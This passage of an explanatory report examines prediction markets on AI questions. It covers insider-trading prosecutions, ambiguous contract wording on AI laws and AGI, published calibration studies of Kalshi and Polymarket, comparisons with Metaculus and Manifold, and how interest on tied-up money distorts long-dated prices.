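Spagnuolo entered no plea when he first appeared in court, and he left custody on a $2.25 million bond, Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026) reports. The CFTC is suing him separately for repayment, fines and a trading ban (FX News Group's *CFTC charges Google employee with insider trading on Polymarket*). In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges. As Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) explains, they did not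 exactly deny that he had used Google's information. They argued that:

- the bets were ordinary gambling and not swaps, the type of financial contract that US commodities law covers;
- the United States has no authority over a foreigner who bets on a foreign platform;
- the search data had no commercial value to Google.

Another case may settle the first argument. Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier who helped plan the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, has pleaded not guilty to charges that he used classified information to bet on the operation. In early December 2026 he was about to stand trial in New York, and the court had deferred to trial the question of whether his contracts were swaps, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*.

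### Do insiders make prices more accurate?

Alexander argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want information, because it should only increase accuracy. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, used to make a similar case. In 2025 he praised the site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. If an OpenAI employee knows that a model is coming on Thursday and buys Yes until the price reaches 95 cents, everybody who looks at the price learns that the launch is very likely.

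They may not learn it early enough to be useful. The suspicious browser bets came in the last 40 hours and the GPT-5.2 bets in the last week. Insiders also want to buy cheaply, so they have a reason to spread purchases over several wallets and keep the price from rising until they finish buying.

Insiders can also make prices less informative at other times. Suppose public information puts the chance of a launch at 50%. Of every 100 people who trade, 10 know the answer and the other 90 guess, split evenly between Yes and No. If the launch is coming, 55 of the 100 will buy Yes; if not, 45 will. An order to buy Yes therefore raises the probability of a launch to 55%, so anyone who sells Yes must charge at least 55 cents to break even. Similarly, an order to sell Yes lowers the probability to 45%, so a buyer can pay at most 45 cents. The ten insiders thus create a ten-cent gap between the bid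 and the ask. The other traders pay for it, and some will stop trading, which leaves a thinner market for questions where nobody has inside knowledge.

The argument for accuracy also assumes that insiders don't influence the event they bet on. One Polymarket contract on the war in Ukraine depended on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before settlement, the maps changed to show, falsely, that Russia had captured a town, and the contract paid those who had bet on Yes. The institute disowned the change and dismissed a staff member. Similarly, an employee at an AI company with a large bet on a launch date could be tempted to delay the launch.

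Insider trading can also harm employers. According to the complaint, as summarised in Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), Google kept its search rankings secret because early disclosure could reduce public interest, advertising revenue and the value of a coordinated launch. An AI company has similar reasons to hide a release date, and a rival that saw the contract's price jump could bring forward its own announcement.

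### What the rules forbid

Kalshi bans insider trading. The company told ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) that its staff check suspicious customers against employment records and social media, and that they opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and at least as many in the first three months of 2026. Kalshi can run these checks because it knows who its customers are. Polymarket's international exchange doesn't require identification, Hively points out, so outsiders do much of the investigating there.

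OpenAI forbids employees to use confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. Google called Spagnuolo's alleged bets "a serious breach of our policies" and put him on leave, although the tool he used was open to all employees, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026). Wide access matters for release contracts too, because the more people can look up a launch date, the more likely one of them is to bet on it.

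The federal cases rest on the idea that taking an employer's confidential information and trading on it is fraud. The CFTC considers event contracts to be swaps, which would bring such trades under its authority. If the courts disagree, prosecutors will lose the commodities charge, though wire fraud is a separate offence.

### Contracts on AI laws

Contracts on legislation are ambiguous in other ways. The title of Polymarket's "AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?" doesn't name a legislature or a country, and "passed" could refer to a vote or to a law that has taken effect. A list on Struct showed the contract at 100% for Yes on about $132,000 of volume, less than a twentieth of the volume on GPT-5.

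California's SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models, illustrates that last distinction. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. A contract on whether the bill would pass would have paid Yes, while one on whether it would become law would have paid No. Similarly, in 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

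Trading in the moratorium contract was too thin for small price changes to mean much. If $930 could move the GPT-5.5 contract by five points, a few thousand dollars could probably make a bill's prospects seem to improve overnight. A veto also depends on one person, whose advisers may know the decision in advance.

Markets on companies can provide better evidence about government policy. In early 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American firm. Polymarket's price for Anthropic reaching a valuation above $500 billion that year fell from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%, as Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten. Another market, which tracked Anthropic's valuation, fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and returned to $550 billion within days. Alexander concluded from the second market that the designation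 had no effect, although the Polymarket price had regained only half of its loss.

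## Measured accuracy and the comparison with Metaculus and Manifold

Showing whether prices are accurate on average takes a large number of settled contracts, rather than one well-timed bet or one misleading title. Two studies published in 2026 draw on hundreds of thousands of Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. Neither gives a separate score for AI, so their findings may not all apply to it.

### Does more money make a price more accurate?

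Dan Schwarz, founder of the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, wrote the Asterisk essay. He began with about 194,000 markets on the two platforms and removed sports, cryptocurrency, weather, entertainment and other categories he considered never useful, which left 13,500. FutureSearch's tools then sorted these by the benefit they might offer, such as warning of a risk or showing whether a policy would take effect, and Schwarz adjusted the criteria until he was satisfied. He ended up with 6,797 potentially useful markets, or 3.5% of the original number, and 5,703 of the 6,797 had settled.

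Schwarz compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with outcomes, using the Brier score and a measure of calibration. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the total, those with more volume were more accurate. He found no statistically significant link among shorter markets. The pattern held on both platforms and among markets he had judged useless, so it doesn't depend on his idea of usefulness.

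To explain why money would help only in long markets, Schwarz suggests that the busiest markets are on entertaining topics, which attract less informed traders, and that experts take time to arrive. A few people betting thousands of dollars each can also produce a large volume without adding much knowledge. Another, simpler reason may be that the answers to many questions are almost known a week before settlement, so there are few mistakes left for extra money to correct.

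Most weekly and monthly top-model contracts probably belong to the short group. If so, the prices in Polymarket's December 2025 market don't deserve more trust than those in its August 2026 market just because the first had $36 million in volume and the second had $3 million. Volume should matter more for contracts on AGI, which can run for years, but these often have little of it. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* puts volume on that Polymarket contract at $78,000 in June 2026, from 504 traders, or about $155 each.

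Very thin markets can forecast poorly even a few days ahead. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) examined 24 contracts on House of Representatives races that Kalshi opened six days before the 2024 election, which together drew less than $250,000, or about $10,000 each. Kalshi's Brier score was 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, while the polling site FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192. Because all the races were on one day, a single national surprise could have made many of the prices less accurate at once. Still, Polymarket's 2026 mathematics contract was about as thin, having drawn roughly $10,000 by August.

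### Schwarz's verdict on AI contracts

Schwarz thinks that AI markets could in principle produce new and valuable information, but that the existing ones are "too low-quality to be useful to anyone making a decision". He can't imagine a customer using these prices to choose a model, a firm using them to choose a supplier or a policymaker using them to choose a regulation. His main example is Kalshi's weekly contract on the best AI, which covers too short a period to plan around and relies on Arena, a ranking he says AI experts don't consider credible.

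This is persuasive for weekly top-model contracts. Customers can check Arena for free to see which models people like, and a forecast of the same list a few days later adds little. It is less persuasive for release contracts. A software company about to build a product on OpenAI's current model would want to know that traders saw a 93% chance of GPT-5.5 arriving the next day. Schwarz notes that many markets like this only make private information public, but that information is still useful to people outside OpenAI. His verdict also concerns the contracts' design, and a badly designed contract can still have a well-calibrated price.

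Schwarz's filters probably removed most of the AI contracts before he added up the volume, which would explain why his $25 million for top-model questions is so far below Polymarket's own figures. He mentions only "some dozens" of AI markets, but each company has its own contract every month, so eight companies over eight months would make 64. Filtering by category can also remove relevant contracts by accident. For example, the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, which lists Kalshi's contracts, puts one on whether any company will achieve AGI under "Financials", a Kalshi category that Schwarz left out.

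### The same price can mean different things

The second study covers far more trading. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts, up to the end of 2025, to test how calibration changes with the subject and the time left until settlement. Le fitted this equation to each group of trades:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Here *p* is the price and *q* is how often the event happened. If prices are perfectly calibrated, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. When *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so likely events happen more often than their prices suggest and unlikely ones less often. When *b* is below 1, prices are too extreme. These are some of Le's values of *b* for Kalshi:

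| Subject | 1–2 days before settlement | 2–7 days | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

A political contract at 70 cents a week before settlement implies a chance of about 83%, given a value of 1.83 and *a* close to zero. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%, as were prices for most subjects on Kalshi more than a month before settlement.

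Politics had the worst calibration of the six subjects but the best Brier score, 0.119 compared with 0.185 for sports. Political prices separated likely events from unlikely ones very well, even though the percentages didn't match how often the events happened. A platform that advertises a low Brier score may therefore have prices that readers shouldn't take as literal probabilities.

Le's subjects do not include science and technology. On Polymarket, technology launches fall into a group called "Other", which makes up 42.5% of the markets and has no calibration result of its own. Le's model also predicted poorly for subjects it had not seen, so it can't safely be used to estimate calibration for AI. With *a* again at zero, a 15-cent contract more than a month from settlement implies a chance of about 5% if AI behaves like politics and about 16% if it behaves like entertainment.

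Among AI contracts, those on AI laws fit Le's categories best, because the political category includes government policy. Le's results for that category suggest that an unlikely bill is less likely to pass than its price implies, though much of the political trading was on elections. Le also excluded all trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents, so the results don't cover prices like Google's 97.25% on Polymarket in November 2026.

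### The missing score for AI

No published study appears to score the AI contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi separately, or to compare them with identical questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Schwarz wanted to compare the four platforms but found too few questions in common.

Scores from different sets of questions are a poor substitute for scores on the same questions. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* (2026) analysed 7,661 markets and found a Brier score of 0.025 a day before settlement, far better than the 0.15 to 0.20 it cites for expert forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, but it warns that the experts had harder questions. Scores on top-model contracts would overstate a market's skill even more. If two companies were each priced at a 50% chance of finishing first and eight others at zero, the ten contracts would have an average Brier score of 0.05,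 even though the prices did not favour either of the two.

A fair test would use the same questions on the same dates. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* did this for questions that a program had copied from Metaculus to Manifold, but it covered all subjects, not just AI, and neither site uses real money. A student planned to compare at least 150 pairs of Polymarket and Manifold markets with identical rules, on subjects such as sport, politics and awards. A Manifold market, *Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?*, gave Polymarket a 44% chance of a significant win. The developer wasabipesto's site Brier.fyi tracks the accuracy of all four platforms and would be a natural place to publish a separate score for AI questions.

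Metaculus has a longer record. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports Brier scores of 0.127 for the site's crowd forecast and 0.122 for a second forecast that Metaculus calculates from the same users' answers. The scores differed little overall, but the difference could be significant in some categories, including AI. The method used to combine the same users' answers can therefore affect accuracy on AI questions.

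### Four forecasts of AGI

All four platforms have forecasts about AGI, but readers can easily end up comparing forecasts of different events. According to The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI*, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket in December 2025 gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026, while Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, even odds over ten years would mean about 7% a year. The real-money markets' odds of an announcement by OpenAI alone were thus roughly twice the yearly chance that Manifold's forecast implies for AGI from any developer.

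Polymarket's rules require OpenAI or an official representative to announce that it has created AGI. Kalshi's contract depends on whether OpenAI announces that it has "attained AGI", and its only settlement source is OpenAI, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. Neither contract includes a test that the system must pass, and OpenAI could announce AGI without having built it, or build it and say nothing.

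Under the rules in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, Kalshi's contract on any company settles as Yes only if a company says outright that it has achieved AGI or uses an equivalent verb such as "developed". A claim to have an "AGI-level" system doesn't count. But a start-up with no remarkable technology could settle the contract as Yes with a press release if at least two of the listed news organisations had covered its funding or profiled it.

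Metaculus asks about the technology itself. Its criteria require a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges can send text, images and audio to try to expose it as an AI. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, answer expert-level exam questions and solve programming problems. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these criteria. Other Manifold questions have looser criteria. One that *Forecasting AGI* discusses requires a system that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can", which leaves much more to the judgment of the person who settles it.

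| Platform | What has to happen | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI | April 2026 | 15% before 2027; 26% before 2028; 44% before 2030 |
| Kalshi | Any company announces AGI | June 2026 | 64% before 2029; 71% before 2030; 73% before 2031 |
| Metaculus | One system passes all the tests | October 2026 | Even odds by November 2030 |
| Manifold | The same tests as Metaculus | April 2026 | Average year of 2036 |

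Kalshi's traders thought some company would probably announce AGI before 2029, while Metaculus forecasters expected AI to pass the site's tests around the end of 2030. Both could be right if companies claim AGI before their systems can pass every test. Even within one site, forecasts depend heavily on the definition. In October 2026, the even-odds date for Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI, which uses easier tests, was September 2027, more than three years earlier than for the harder tests.

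The last two rows are a rare case of the same question on two platforms, but they report different statistics. Metaculus gives the median, the date with half the probability on each side, while Manifold gives the average, which a few very late possibilities can make years later. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2050, the median would be 2030 and the average 2036. The two crowds may therefore disagree much less than the six-year gap suggests.

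None of these forecasts is very stable or precise. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 by late October 2025, and back in 2030 a year later. Kalshi's prices for an announcement by any company are also odd. They imply that if nobody has announced AGI by the start of 2029, there is a 19% chance of an announcement that year (7 / 36), but if nobody has by the start of 2030, the chance for that year is only 7% (2 / 29). Traders might believe that a long silence would mean AI had stalled, but it is at least as likely that few people trade the later contract carefully.

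### Money tied up for years

Traders give up the interest their money could earn elsewhere, which distorts the prices of long contracts most. If a savings account pays 4% a year, someone who is certain that no AGI announcement will come within a year will pay at most 96 cents for a No share that pays $1 at the end of the year (1 / 1.04 = 0.96), so Yes can stay near 4 cents.

Interest also discourages buyers of Yes. A trader who puts the chance of AGI at 1% should pay at most 0.96 cents for Yes and at most 95.2 cents for No. If Yes costs 3 cents and No costs 97, the trader expects to earn more from the savings account than from either bet, and so makes neither. For a one-year contract, the range of prices at which a trader makes neither bet is always about 4 cents wide. This hardly matters when the price is 50 cents, but a price of 4 cents can be consistent with a chance of either 0.2% or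 4%.

The longer a contract has to run, the more its price can differ from traders' estimates. If Kalshi's 73-cent contract on AGI before 2031 paid no interest, a trader who bought it in June 2026 would have had money tied up for up to four and a half years. Traders who put the chance anywhere between 68% and 87% would then have had no financial reason to correct the price, because they could expect to earn more from interest elsewhere.

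Exchanges can reduce the distortion by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi has paid it on open positions as well as unused cash, and Polymarket has paid it on selected long-running markets. The remaining distortion depends on the difference between the exchange's rate and the rate traders could get elsewhere. If the exchange pays 3% when a bank pays 4%, the distortion in the price of a one-year contract shrinks to about 1 cent.

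Interest doesn't explain every overpriced long shot, though. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the economist Alan Cole bet his life savings of $342,195 on Kalshi that Elon Musk's cost-cutting programme, DOGE, would fail to reduce the federal budget by a certain amount. He knew enough about the budget to regard a cut of that size as impossible, and he made 37% in a year. If he bought at one price, No cost him about 73 cents, so Yes was at about 27 cents. Interest of 4% explains only 4 of those cents. The other 23 remained because too few people with Cole's knowledge were prepared to risk that much money. An AGI contract may be overpriced for the same reason, and it is harder to be certain about AGI than about the federal budget.

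### What each platform does best

Polymarket and Kalshi give people a financial reason to find news and trade on it quickly, so they suit questions that settle within days or weeks. The market price for GPT-5.5's release moved within hours of a leak that a volunteer forecaster might not have bothered to update on. Kalshi has short, fairly strict rules, while Polymarket attracts more money to questions about the top AI model.

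Metaculus is better suited to distant events, because forecasters don't have to tie up any money. It can give a range of dates, such as its middle estimate for AGI of March 2028 to October 2036, whereas a betting site needs a separate contract for each deadline. It can also include questions that wouldn't make sense as bets, such as whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, since nobody would be alive to collect on a Yes. The crowd puts the chance of that at 1%. The weakness of Metaculus is that forecasters lose no money if they are careless or leave an old answer in place for months.

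Anyone can write a question on Manifold, so readers can often find the exact question they want when the real-money sites didn't list it, as with the mathematics medal. But the person who wrote the question usually decides how it resolves, the definitions vary in quality, and play money is a weaker incentive than dollars.

Two members of Manifold's team, Stephen Grugett and Ian Philips, have announced MNX, an exchange that tries to combine real money with better AI questions. One of its contracts is on the highest score any AI will reach by the end of 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't depend on Arena's votes. Grugett told Astral Codex Ten that the purpose is hedging, which means using a bet as insurance. A company whose software would lose customers if AI improved quickly could bet on a high score, and the winnings would cover part of its losses. Such a company might accept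 a slightly bad price, just as people pay more for home insurance than they expect to get back. Well-informed traders could profit by taking the other side of these bets, which would give them a reason to study AI questions that gamblers find dull.
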